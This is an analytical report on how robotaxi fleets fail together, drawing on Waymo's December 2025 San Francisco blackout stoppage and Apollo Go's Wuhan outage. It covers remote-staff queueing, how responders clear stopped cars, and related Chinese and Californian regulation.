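Twenty calls an hour at 6 minutes each is 120 minutes of work, enough to keep two agents busy, so ten agents would seem more than enough. If the calls were independent and came at a steady average rate, the usual model (a Poisson distribution) would predict more than 40 calls in only about one hour in 40,000. A manager who had never seen a common-cause failure might cut the team to five.

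Calls for help can no longer be assumed to be independent when one fault stops a hundred cars. The call centre gets as many calls in a few minutes as it would normally get in five busy hours, and even years of records from ordinary days would not show that this could happen.

Hiring enough staff for peak call volume is expensive. Filling one seat around the clock takes about 4.2 employees working 40 hours a week, so going from 10 seats to 50 would take about 168 more people, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. Most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. Training other employees to answer calls in an emergency is cheaper, but the operator has to be able to reach them at nine in the evening.

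The Chinese transport ministry's guideline expected one remote safety officer for every three cars. If Baidu had that many officers on duty, they could have phoned the passengers of a hundred stopped cars within minutes, provided they could still look up the passengers' numbers. Nobody in the published accounts mentions getting such a call. Waymo told a regulator that its staff contact riders when a car's software detects an interrupted trip.

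Outsiders can't easily check how close a company is to its limit. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven American companies it questioned, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars.

### Waymo's stoppage in San Francisco

Waymo's stoppage in December 2025 is the best-documented case of a robotaxi company's remote staff falling behind. On Saturday 20 December, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the affected area.

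Waymo's cars could cross an intersection where the traffic lights were out by themselves, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation first. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when its service was small, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars crossed more than 7,000 signals that were out that day.

Waymo (2026) explained in its later filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that after a car asks for confirmation, it waits until somebody answers. The answer usually comes quickly, but that evening some cars stood at intersections while their requests were in the queue.

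The times below come from that filing and from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), in which the agency (SFMTA) also presented records from the city's emergency services:

- **Noon:** Waymo's cars began to meet dark signals, without notable trouble at first.
- **2:20 pm:** Firefighters reached the burning substation and found a Waymo car blocking traffic. They had to move it to make room for other fire crews.
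- **About 3 pm:** Waymo started to recall some cars because its own facilities had lost power.
- **About 5 pm:** Requests to remote staff clearly exceeded the usual level, and replies slowed down.
- **5:14 pm:** The city dispatched an ambulance, which a disabled Waymo car then stopped on the way. It arrived 40 minutes late.
- **5:55 pm:** Waymo suspended its ride service.
- **6 to 8 pm:** The city received the largest number of reports about stopped cars, although the service had already closed.
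- **The next day:** Waymo resumed service, except where the power was still out.

After the service closed, cars remained on the streets because they still had to drive through the same dark intersections to reach a parking place or depot.

Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without help, so many cars must have stopped more than once. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Several accounts wrongly give the number of stops as the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by the county's transport authority, SFCTA (2026), both report about 1,500 robotaxis.

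The number of stops is also an imperfect measure of the backlog. Waymo's count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, and a two-minute stop counts the same as one that blocked a street for an hour. Waymo has not published how long each stop lasted.

At the commission's conference on 9 January, Waymo's representative withheld the number of stalled cars as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, the company voluntarily published the number of stops.

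### How the requests got out of hand

Waymo does not explain why its staff coped for five hours and then fell behind, but a rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose 800 cars each send one request every ten minutes, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. Answering them all would take 40 people. If the cars meet twice as many dark traffic signals and send a request every five minutes, it would take 80.

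Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Seventy agents could comfortably handle the first case, but in the second the queue would never shrink. The request rates are invented, and not all 829 cars were on the road at once, but a queue can form quickly when requests arrive faster than staff can handle them.

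In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests, as one of several possible explanations, that poor handling of the requests may have made the delays worse. He has seen inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and writes that they could make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. If staff answer requests strictly in order, they may clear a car that cannot move because the one in front is still waiting for help.

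Smith wrote this soon after the event and labelled it speculation. He also considered whether the cars had lost their wireless links, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out cellular networks. In its filing, Waymo mentions only the volume of requests. Most of the cars must have had a working link at some point, since the company was able to direct its fleet to pull over and park. Patchy coverage may still have slowed some replies.

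Waymo's hotline for emergency services also became overloaded. Between about 3 and 8 pm, the city's dispatchers called it 31 times and were on the phone for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The city's 911 line received about 40% more calls than on an average day, mostly unrelated to robotaxis, so the dispatchers had little time to spare. In the end, the mayor contacted Waymo directly.

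This delay should have been easy to prevent. Thirty-one calls in five hours is about one every ten minutes, which two or three dedicated staff could probably have handled. There had also been some warning. SFMTA reports that in June 2025 dispatchers made five calls to the same hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, without an effective response.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, so its cars have more context and send fewer requests. It also has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights, so staff can act sooner. Its representatives told a city hearing on 2 March that the company had given hotline staff more training, improved its staffing for major incidents and started dealing with the most urgent problems first.

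The blackout marking is probably the most useful of these because it prevents requests from reaching the queue, but it only helps in power cuts. An earthquake or a fault in Waymo's own software could produce many requests of other kinds, and the company would then depend on its alerts, triage and extra staff. Waymo did not say at the hearing how many people it had added.

California responded with rules that require companies to answer emergency services within 30 seconds and to direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). From 1 July 2026, state law also requires a dedicated phone line for emergency officials and a two-way voice device in every driverless car, according to the California State Assembly.

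The 30-second rule would have greatly helped the dispatcher who waited 53 minutes. But it does not apply to passengers, and a quick answer does not guarantee that the person answering can move the car. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argued that regulators should also address how companies use remote staff.

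### How far the comparison with Wuhan goes

In both cities, many cars needed human help at the same time, and callers could not get through. The causes were probably different. Waymo's cars ran into an outside problem and sent staff more requests than they could answer. Baidu's cars may have lost their connection to the backend, though nobody has confirmed this.

More remote staff would have helped in San Francisco, because a car could usually drive on once someone answered its call for help. In Wuhan, they might have comforted passengers and called the police, but they could not have restarted a car that couldn't receive their instructions. A blackout marking would not have helped either, because the car would have had to receive it as an update.

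According to Waymo, its stopped cars were waiting for an answer, and most later drove on. FintecDaily's description of the stops as a "minimal risk strategy" does not fit that account very well.

An older case is closer to what experts suspect happened in Wuhan. In San Francisco on 28 June 2022, nearly 60 robotaxis run by the American company Cruise lost contact with its servers, according to *When Self-Driving Cars Won't Drive*. Cruise's cars had lost contact at least four times since May and could not move for long periods. So by the time of the Wuhan outage, the industry had known for almost four years that a server problem could stop dozens of cars at once.

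Waymo and the city of San Francisco have published times, counts and call lengths, but Baidu has published none of these for the Wuhan outage. As a result, nobody outside the company can tell whether the SOS calls failed because of the original fault or because too many people were calling.

### Remedies and what they cost

**A separate voice link** would let the SOS button work even when the driving data and the backend fail. Each car would need a second modem on another mobile network, a small battery, and a phone number that bypasses the backend. The operator would have to pay for the equipment and a subscription for each car, and test the link regularly, since an unused backup can fail unnoticed. The link would help little if all its calls went to the same ten agents, so some should go to a second call centre.

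**Triage by location** would put passengers in live lanes on fast roads ahead of those on quiet streets. Suppose 20 of the 100 callers are on elevated roads. If the ten agents take them first, none of them waits more than 6 minutes, but in random order some would probably wait close to an hour. The other 80 callers wait 33 minutes on average instead of 27. The student and her friends would have been among those 80, which seems fair because they could leave the car safely.

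To triage calls, the operator needs to know where each caller is. An SOS call can carry the car's number, and the operator can match a hotline caller's phone number to an order. Satellite positions are less reliable for telling an elevated road from the street below it, so callers may have to tell an agent or a recorded menu which one they are on. Operators should keep a recent copy of the cars' positions outside the backend, although this requires extra storage and another system to protect against misuse.

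The operator could answer the same question for everyone at once by texting every affected passenger and playing a recording at the start of each hotline call. If this satisfied half of the callers, the longest wait with ten agents would fall from 54 minutes to 24. Texts to passengers' phones are better than messages sent only to the cars, because the cars may be offline.

Broadcasting a message to all passengers takes little effort, but the message is easy to get wrong. Advice to get out of the car could be sensible on a side street and deadly on a ring road, so the broadcast should cover only what is true for everyone. Someone on duty also needs the authority to send it without waiting for senior managers, who may be reluctant to announce that the fleet has failed.

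With automatic alerts, police could start the rescue before passengers finish trying the hotline. The first calls to 122 came more than ten minutes after Zhou's car had probably stopped. An alert sent after two or three minutes might have reached police close to ten minutes sooner, with a list of cars and their positions.

The main drawback is false alarms. If Waymo had alerted San Francisco's police to every stop of two minutes, they would have received more than 1,500 alerts about cars that later drove on by themselves. A single alert for a cluster of stopped cars, with a map that updates automatically, would be much easier to use. The operator could add individual alerts for any car stopped in a fast lane with people inside.

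The alert system also has to keep working during the fault it reports. Under China's 2023 guideline, the local authorities should already receive live data from the cars. If that data does not pass through the operator's backend, the authorities could run their own alarm, triggered when many cars stop moving or sending data at the same time.

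## Clearing stopped cars with police and field crews

Even with an early alert, someone has to travel to each stopped car, get its passengers out and take it off the road. When an ordinary car breaks down, its driver can put it in neutral and help push. A driverless car's gear selector may not respond until the operator's staff unlock it, so the first police to arrive may have to guard a car they cannot move.

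### The response in Wuhan

Traffic and transport authorities went to the scene along with Apollo Go staff, according to Caixin. TechNode reports that officers and rescue teams went from car to car with the company's staff, took the passengers out and towed the cars away.

City News Service reported that an Apollo Go driver came with the officers to Lu's car. The driver probably drove it off the ring road, which would mean that towing was not the only way stopped cars were cleared. The officers may have brought the driver because they could not move the car themselves. Traffic police who happened to be passing rescued Zhou, so who got help first was partly a matter of luck.

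Nobody has published how many crews and tow trucks took part, how many cars people drove away, or who was in charge. It is also unclear when the last car left the road. By the early hours of 1 April, passengers were out of the cars and traffic was recovering, but crews may have left some of the empty cars for later.

### Reaching and securing the car

No public source describes how police or field crews take control of an Apollo Go car. American operators publish guides for first responders (police, firefighters and ambulance crews). Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) and Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025) are the most useful for comparison. The table combines their instructions with what a fast road would require.

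| Step | Who can do it | What they need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the car | Police, field crew | Its last position, or a caller who knows the road, direction and lane |
| Shield it from traffic | Police, road workers | A vehicle with flashing lights, cones |
| Get the passengers out | Police, firefighters, field crew | An unlocked door, or a tool to break a window |
| Stop it from moving by itself | Police, firefighters, field crew | An open door, wheel chocks, confirmation from the operator |
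| Take it away | Remote staff, an authorised driver, a tow crew | A data link, permission to drive, or a flatbed truck |

**Finding the car** also means identifying it, because staff have to unlock the right one out of a hundred that look alike. Waymo asks callers for the car's number, its licence plate and its location, if they know it. On a ring road, the crew also has to enter on the correct side, at a point before the stopped car. A crew that gets this wrong has to drive on to the next exit and come back.

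Responders should shield a stopped car before anyone opens a door. Tesla tells them to pull up behind the robotaxi with their emergency lights on and to "cage" it in front, behind and at the sides. The cage is mainly meant to stop the car from driving off. In the middle of a ring road, it would also block the neighbouring lanes, so police would have to close those lanes or use only a patrol car behind the taxi. The patrol car should stand far enough back that a crash would not push it into the people it protects.

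Responders first need to check whether anyone is in the car. Waymo advises them to look inside and call its hotline. Its staff can unlock the doors remotely, and responders who cannot wait should break a window. If a Tesla robotaxi has no power, someone in the back has to remove a cover at the bottom of the door pocket and pull a cable to open the door, which few passengers would work out in the dark without help.

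Keeping a stopped car from moving protects the crew. A car that stopped because it lost its connection might be able to drive again once the connection returns, perhaps while an officer is standing in front of it. Tesla warns that a stationary car may still be in autonomous mode. The car's hazard lights flash at about twice the normal rate when that mode is off. Waymo's guide describes no such signal, so an officer who has learned one company's lights could misread another's.

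A Waymo car will not drive itself if a door is open, it is in Park, the parking brake is on, or an airbag has gone off. Opening a door also makes a Tesla robotaxi park. Both companies advise leaving a door open and chocking the wheels. On an elevated road, the open door should be on the side with less traffic.

As a last resort, responders can cut a cable to disable the car, which makes it safer to work around but harder to remove. A Waymo car cannot shift out of Park without its 12-volt supply, and Tesla's towing mode also needs low-voltage power.

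### Driving, pushing or towing it away

If a Tesla robotaxi is in a dangerous position, responders should first ask a Tesla representative to move it remotely. If that fails, a uniformed officer can hold a badge up to a camera on the car's door pillar so that the representative can unlock the controls. If that also fails, responders can have the car towed.

Under Waymo's guide, an officer calls the hotline or presses a button on the steering wheel, gives proof of identity if asked, and requests manual mode. The officer then tries to change gear to check that manual mode is on. The guide has no similar option to ask staff to drive the car remotely.

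Pushing works only over short distances. Tesla's staff first have to put the car in neutral or towing mode. Above 8 km/h, this mode cancels itself and the parking brake comes on. Tesla limits winching the car onto a truck or repositioning it to 10 metres at under 5 km/h. Ten metres is barely enough to move a car over by one lane, even with the wheels fully turned.

Both companies recommend towing with a flatbed, because dragging the car on its wheels can cause serious damage. In a Tesla, the turning wheels can also make the rear motor generate power and overheat, and in rare cases start a fire. A truck that lifts only two wheels therefore needs dollies under the other two. Flatbeds have to get through the queue behind the stopped cars, unless police close the road and bring them in from the other end.

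The quicker methods all depend on the operator's staff, and most also need a data link to the car. Staff cannot check an officer's badge through the car's camera if the car is offline. If Apollo Go's cars worked the same way and had lost contact with their backend, police could not have unlocked them. The driver who came for Lu's car must have had some local means of control, or the connection had returned by then.

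If nobody at the company answers, Waymo's guide advises responders to move the car by "appropriate means" and accept that this will probably damage its sensors. The advice is sensible for a fire crew blocked by one car, but it is of little use for clearing a hundred.

Some cars, such as the robotaxis of the American company Zoox, have no steering wheel or pedals to unlock. Axios reports that the fire department in Austin, Texas, had raised concerns with the company about how responders would take control of them. The variety of vehicles is also a problem, because an officer at the side of a highway needs one short procedure that works on all of them. Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a state police page, lists 18 responder plans, each for a different operator or type of vehicle.

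### How long it takes to clear 100 cars

Suppose 100 cars have stopped and 15 field crews are available. Each crew needs 30 minutes per car, including the drive to it. The crews clear 15 cars in each round, so they need seven rounds, and the last car leaves after three and a half hours. For *N* cars, *k* crews and *m* minutes per car, the time is

*T* = (*N* / *k*) × *m*,

with *N* / *k* rounded up to a whole number.

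| Situation | Cars to clear by hand | Teams | Minutes per car | Last car gone after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Field crews only | 100 | 15 | 30 | 3 h 30 min |
| Traffic slows the crews down | 100 | 15 | 45 | 5 h 15 min |
| Staff restart 60 cars remotely | 40 | 15 | 30 | 1 h 30 min |
| 15 police teams also move cars | 100 | 30 | 30 | 2 h |
| Remote restarts and police teams | 40 | 30 | 30 | 1 h |

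The first result roughly fits a night when the last passengers got out in the early hours, but the inputs are invented, and many other combinations would fit too. The example also counts time only from when all 15 crews are ready, so passengers wait longer than it shows if the operator has to call people in from home. A crew should have at least two people, so that one can drive the taxi away and the other can drive the crew's own vehicle off the ring road.

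Remote restarts save the most time when they work. In San Francisco in December 2025, more than 96% of Waymo's 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The remainder, fewer than 64 stops, is consistent with WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*, which reports that people had to retrieve more than 60 cars. But Waymo could still communicate with most of its cars. If the backend is down, the operator can't restart any cars remotely until it repairs the fault, so it should send crews out without waiting for the repair. An analyst who spoke to Wang similarly said that operators should not delay intervention once a fault occurs.

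Police teams halve the number of cars per team in this example, and they may help more than that in practice because patrols are already spread across the city. Somebody has to shield each stopped car anyway, and if the same officers can also drive it to the next ramp, they don't have to stand behind it until a field crew arrives.

Clearing the cars in the most dangerous positions first greatly reduces the risk, though it does not clear the road any sooner. Suppose 20 of the 100 cars are in fast lanes or have passengers in live lanes. If the 15 crews take these first, they clear all 20 within an hour, after 38 minutes on average. In random order, the average is 1 hour 56 minutes, and a passenger could wait the full three and a half hours. The other 80 cars then take 2 hours 15 minutes on average, about 20 minutes longer than in random order. That delay matters little if most of them are empty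 or on quiet streets.

Crews could go further and take out only the passengers at first. If every car were occupied and each rescue took 10 minutes, everyone would be out after 70 minutes. The crews would then have to return to every car, and at 25 minutes per visit, the last car would leave after more than four hours. Each empty car would remain a hazard to other drivers until a crew removed it. Rescuing passengers first therefore makes sense on slow streets, where an empty car is mostly a nuisance, but in a fast lane the crew should remove the car on the first visit.

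### What California requires

California has the most detailed rules on how robotaxi companies must work with responders. The state finalised them on 28 April 2026, and the main duties towards responders apply from 1 July, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Staff have 30 seconds to answer the emergency line, two minutes to direct cars out of an area, and 30 seconds to respond when somebody uses the car's two-way voice device.

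None of these limits is a deadline for getting a stopped car off the road. The two-minute limit covers only the company's instruction to its cars, and a company whose backend has failed might send that instruction on time to cars that cannot receive it. The California DMV, which issues permits to robotaxi companies, says in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it brought the definition of the area into line with state law after some commenters objected that the draft went further than the law.

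The people who answer also need some control over the car. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) requires that they be able to immobilise it, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. This would have helped the San Francisco firefighters who found a Waymo car blocking their way to the burning substation, as long as the car was online.

An override that police could use without the company's help would work in more situations. The department's April announcement listed access to manual override systems among the new requirements. But the State Assembly describes the duties as applying "if the AV is equipped with an override system", so the rules do not seem to require every car to have one.

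Companies must also publish a plan for responders, including instructions for driving or removing the car with or without help from remote staff. The Waymo and Tesla guides described above date from 2025, before the new rules.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies with commercial fleets to have a redundant communications network and to describe what they will do, including the roles of the staff involved, if the network fails or a car reaches a minimal risk condition. A marked-up draft of the testing rules from January 2026 also contains the words "response time, number of personnel, location of personnel", but the adopted rules for commercial fleets do not. A company can therefore meet this requirement without committing to a number of field crews, the figure that matters most for clearing a hundred cars.

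California may get better data because companies there have to report each "vehicle immobilization", a stop in an active lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or a human drives it, on the spot or remotely. The report must include the road's speed limit, how many minutes the car stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at the same time. Similar reports from Wuhan would resolve many of the open questions about that night. Most of the San Francisco stops probably wouldn't meet the definition, however, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves.

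### Whether police should move the cars

The best argument for letting police move the cars is that they often arrive first. Zhou was still waiting for the company's specialist when the passing officers rescued her. Waiting for a field crew also leaves officers, passengers and other drivers exposed to traffic for longer. In Axios' *Texas Testbed* (2026), an official from Austin's fire department asks for rules that give responders more authority to "take control" of the cars. A month earlier, a Waymo robotaxi had blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in the city.

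Police and firefighters in the United States already clear stopped robotaxis. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identified at least six cases, although Waymo has its own roadside team. In Redwood City, California, a Waymo employee wanted officers at the scene to drive the car away and find other transport for its passenger.

Officials in San Francisco have objected to this. At a hearing in March 2026, a member of the city's governing board argued that first responders "should not be AAA roadside assistance" (AAA is an American motoring club), according to The Machine Herald (2026), an automated news site that summarised TechCrunch's reporting. In the example above, if pairs of officers clear 50 of the 100 cars at half an hour each, they spend 50 officer-hours on it, all in one evening while the emergency lines are busy.

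Misuse is a bigger problem for some designs than others. A single code that unlocks every car would soon leak, and a thief or kidnapper could then drive off with a passenger in the back. Tesla's badge check is safer because a representative looks at the officer and approves one car at a time. But it doesn't work when the connection is down, and a convincing fake badge might fool a representative who has dozens of requests waiting.

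A better backup would be a physical key or a one-time code that works offline and limits the car to walking pace or slightly faster. The car would record each use, sound a warning and switch off its automated driving until staff had checked it. At 10 km/h, an officer could drive 500 metres to a ramp in three minutes, followed by a patrol car, and a thief would not get far. The feature would still need testing, because an attacker could exploit a flaw in it to stop cars.

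Officers also need practice. Tesla recommends that responders who have never driven one of its cars learn the controls beforehand. Waymo's *First Responders* reports that the company has trained more than 35,000 first responders in person and produced an online course with the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), an American road safety body. According to GHSA, tow-truck operators need this knowledge too. They would do much of the work of clearing cars in a backend failure.

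The effect on operators is harder to judge, but a company that can count on free police help has less reason to pay for crews who are idle most nights. US federal pressure may not change that soon. In July 2026 the head of the US road safety regulator wrote to robotaxi companies about cars that got in the way of emergency crews, and gave them until the end of the month to explain how they would fix the problem. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) notes that it was unclear how the agency would punish the companies.

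Charging the operator for police help would deal with much of this. A city could bill the operator for every car its officers move, at a rate well above the cost of a field crew, and reduce the permitted fleet if the number of cars moved stays high. California's regulator can now restrict fleet sizes, though no rule there ties those limits to how often police have to step in. With such a charge in place, police should have the means to move any car blocking a live lane, and the operator should still have to show that its own crews could clear the road without them.

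## Testing a fleet before it fails, and what China's rules now require

An operator could show that its crews and call centre can handle a mass failure by rehearsing one. Shanghai and Beijing had set tests for driverless cars before the Wuhan outage, but these examined the cars far more than the companies running them.

### Earlier tests in Shanghai and Beijing

In February 2023 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2023) and the city's transport and police authorities issued *上海市无驾驶（安全）员智能网联汽车测试技术方案*, a scheme for testing cars without a safety driver. It applied to Level 4 vehicles that had already been tested with a safety driver on board. The scheme covered how a car recognises and responds to a failure, carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre and communicates with people, and how to test these abilities.

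The 2025 draft from Beijing's municipal market regulator, *智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范 第1部分*, describes tests of passenger cars on a closed site. About 21 of its 32 pages of test methods cover traffic lights, obstacles, pedestrians and other vehicles. About three cover emergency avoidance and minimal risk manoeuvres, and about one covers communication between the car and the cloud.

北京市市场监督管理局's *《智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范 第1部分：乘用车》北京市地方标准编制说明* lists a Baidu company among the organisations that drafted or supported the Beijing tests, along with its competitor Pony.ai, several universities and a police research institute. So Baidu very probably knew that assessors wanted to test the link to the backend. But the standard was only recommended, and neither city's rules applied in Wuhan.

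Both documents cover individual vehicles, and neither Shanghai's stated scope nor Beijing's list of tests includes many cars failing together. An examiner testing one car could still have cut the link to an Apollo Go car in the left lane of a test track and seen within a minute where it stopped. But the examiner would have learned nothing about a queue of 100 callers, or about whether there were enough field crews.

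### The national standard was under way before the outage

China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems is GB 44721-2026. It replaces a recommended standard from 2024, which companies were free to ignore. It appeared four months after the outage, so readers could easily take it for a response to Wuhan, but most of the work came earlier:

- **2025:** The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology started the drafting, according to 经济参考报's *适用于L3级和L4级 自动驾驶系统安全要求国标发布* (2026).
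- **12 February 2026:** The ministry released a draft. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) reports that a Level 3 car would have to move itself somewhere that does not hinder traffic if its driver failed to take over.
- **31 March:** The Apollo Go cars stopped in Wuhan.
- **13 April:** The public comment period closed.
- **17 to 24 June:** The ministry put the draft for approval out for a last, week-long consultation.
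- **30 July:** The national standards authorities issued the standard.
- **1 July 2027:** It takes effect.

IGARR's *China* (2026), published by a research institute in Brussels five days before the outage, lists 18 changes from the 2024 standard. LexisCN's *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026) lists the same 18 for the June draft, including extra requirements for Level 4 systems and a new check of the manufacturer's safety file. The outage therefore did not add a chapter to the standard, but it may have changed the wording inside one, since the drafters still had two weeks of public comments to come and two months to revise the text.

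From July 2027, manufacturers must meet the standard when they apply for approval of a new model. Models that already have approval have until 1 August 2028, according to Internet Info Agency's (2026) report on the June draft. Apollo Go has run its cars under city permits, so it is less clear when the standard will affect taxis already on the road.

### Where a Level 4 car has to stop

Sun Hang, chief engineer at the China Automotive Standardization Research Institute and one of the drafters, explained the rule on stopping in Xinhua's *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* (2026). A Level 3 system is meant to stop the car safely at the side of the road, while a Level 4 system is meant to take it to a safe area, which Sun called a higher requirement. In both cases, the car should end up where it does not obstruct traffic.

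By that description, a car in working order that stops in the fast lane of a ring road has missed the target. But Sun was describing an aim, and a car that is boxed in by trucks or has lost its steering may be unable to achieve it. An assessor would have to judge whether the car did as much as it could.

The wording may not help assessors much. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation*, a law firm's analysis of the draft that was open for comment until April, describes the requirements as mostly qualitative and full of words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient". The firm also found the Level 4 requirements much shorter and more general than those for Level 3, although a Level 4 car has no driver to fall back on. Sidley worked from an AI translation of the draft, so its account of individual clauses needs some caution. Translation errors are less likely to explain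 the contrast between the two levels, because it concerns how much detail each one got.

Chinese authorities approve each vehicle model before sale, whereas American manufacturers certify their own. Where the rules are worded generally, a car that brakes in its lane whenever it loses its connection to the backend could pass or fail depending on how strict the approval body is.

### Remote help and a lost connection

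Under the June draft, a Level 4 system must not rely on remote assistance to drive, and it must keep doing all of the driving while it receives such help (National Business Daily, 2026, *从“证明能开”到“证明安全”*). According to Sidley, the earlier draft allowed remote assistance after collisions and malfunctions and at passengers' request, and set requirements for monitoring communications. TechNode reports that the final text also covers remote assistance.

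These accounts contain no rule on what a car must do when its connection fails. But the ban on relying on remote assistance would make it hard for a manufacturer to argue that a car with working sensors had to stop in the fast lane because a server was down.

Manufacturers may still have a lot of freedom to decide when the manoeuvre starts. For Level 3, the June draft refers to situations, listed in the manufacturer's own safety file, in which the car goes straight to a minimal risk manoeuvre. If the same applies to Level 4, which seems likely, Baidu would decide how many seconds without a connection count as a failure, and an assessor would then judge that choice.

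It is also unclear how the ban fits with remote driving. Smith described a remote driver in Wuhan who steers and brakes when an Apollo Go car needs help. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, an unofficial guide, Chongqing's new regulation, in force since 1 November 2026, expressly covers a remote safety officer taking over a vehicle through a cloud platform. The two rules are compatible if remote driving counts as a separate mode, but the ADS would still have to deal with a fault without assuming that a remote driver is available.

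### Two doubtful claims about the standard

*根据自动驾驶新国标* (汽车显微镜, 2026), a self-published article on the Chinese portal Sina, claims that in a minimal risk manoeuvre the car must always slow down in stages, turn on its hazard lights, change to the emergency lane, and then stop and lock the automated driving system, without skipping a step.

The reported clauses do not support this. Sun described where the car should end up but gave no sequence. National Business Daily's account of the June draft covers when the manoeuvre starts and what state it must reach. Sidley mentions the ability to change lanes and to stop where the car does not obstruct traffic, which gives the third step some basis, but as a capability rather than a stage in a compulsory order.

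The article also undermines its own claim. In its account, the hazard lights come on while the car is slowing down, so the first two steps happen together. The car can also skip the third step, the lane change, and stop in its original lane if traffic is in the way. The four steps probably describe a normal stop on a road with an emergency lane reasonably well. If they were a fixed rule, they would be dangerous for a car that can no longer detect its surroundings, and impossible to follow where there is no emergency lane.

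汽车显微镜 presents the lane change as an improvement on the stops in Wuhan and San Francisco. Sidley found the lane change in the draft that was already public when the Wuhan cars stopped.

The other claim, about liability, comes from Ji Xuehong, an academic at North China University of Technology. He told 经济参考报 that the standard makes manufacturers responsible for crashes the vehicle causes within its operating conditions, and drivers responsible if they do not take over within 10 seconds. Such a rule would be unusual in a technical standard. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that in September 2026 the Supreme People's Court instructed judges to decide compensation under the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law. Ji also said that cars must pull over and not stop in the middle of the road, which agrees much better with what Sun said.

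### How a manufacturer has to prove safety

The standard requires an ADS to drive at least as safely as a qualified and attentive human driver. To show this, a manufacturer must compile a safety file, which engineers elsewhere call a safety case. The file consists of claims about the system, arguments for each claim, and evidence such as test data.

For the kind of failure suspected in Wuhan, an entry could look like this:

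- **Claim:** A backend failure does not leave a car standing in a live lane if it can still see, steer and brake.
- **Argument:** The car carries its own map. When the link fails, it drives to the next exit or shoulder and stops there.
- **Evidence:** Results from cutting the link on a track and in simulation, at many points on many types of road.

An assessor could then challenge the argument. For instance, the next exit might be closed, or a bad software update might have both cut the link and damaged the planner.

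The June draft treats simulation, track tests and road tests as one body of evidence. Manufacturers have to show that their simulator matches how real cars behave, which is important for any test with a hundred cars because most of it has to be simulated. They also need a safety management system that keeps operating once the cars are on the road. This requirement gives assessors a reason to ask about common-cause failures, although none of the published accounts mentions a test in which many cars fail together.

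The ministry plans supporting standards on test methods and on a system for exchanging and managing data on safety incidents, according to Xinhua's *自动驾驶系统安全要求国家标准发布* (2026). If that system counts a stop in a live lane as an incident even when nobody is hurt, investigators could compare the next outage with earlier ones.

A vehicle standard is not well suited to testing an operator's call centres and field crews. City rules can do that more easily. Under measures that Shanghai put into force on 30 October 2026, an operator must send staff to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes. It must also have one remote safety officer per car, unless the authorities approve a lower ratio, down to one for every three cars. These figures come from the summary in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, which does not specify whether staff must arrive within 15 minutes or only set out.

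The difference is large when many cars stop. An operator could easily dispatch 15 crews to the first 15 cars, but it would need close to 100 crews to reach 100 cars within 15 minutes. Shanghai's measures cover test and demonstration vehicles. An earlier consultation draft, *上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范实施办法（修订稿）*, also assigned a public platform to collect the cars' data and monitor them. Such a platform could detect that a whole fleet had stopped before the operator reported it.

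### The draft road safety law

The proposed revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would put some of this into national legislation. Its chapter on automated driving, Articles 95 to 103, includes several provisions that would affect an outage:

- A new model would have to pass a test of whether it obeys traffic rules before the authorities approve it for production or import (Article 96).
- To avoid responsibility for a violation committed while the ADS was active, the manufacturer or importer would have to prove that the ADS was not the cause (Article 97).
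- Police could obtain the car's data after a crash, and the manufacturer would have to cooperate (Article 98).
- Ministries would assess the road safety risks of automated driving functions, and could order a manufacturer to suspend their use or recall the cars (Article 101).

Article 101 would probably be the most useful after an outage like Wuhan's, because it depends on risk and does not require a crash. Article 98 is narrower. It would give police the right to data from the damaged cars, but not clearly from a hundred cars that stopped without hitting anything. Extending it to any stop that blocks a live lane would be a small change.

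Article 96 again concerns the individual vehicle. The mandatory test standard that would probably support it went out for comment in draft on 3 September. A car can obey every traffic rule during such a test and still belong to a fleet that fails all at once.

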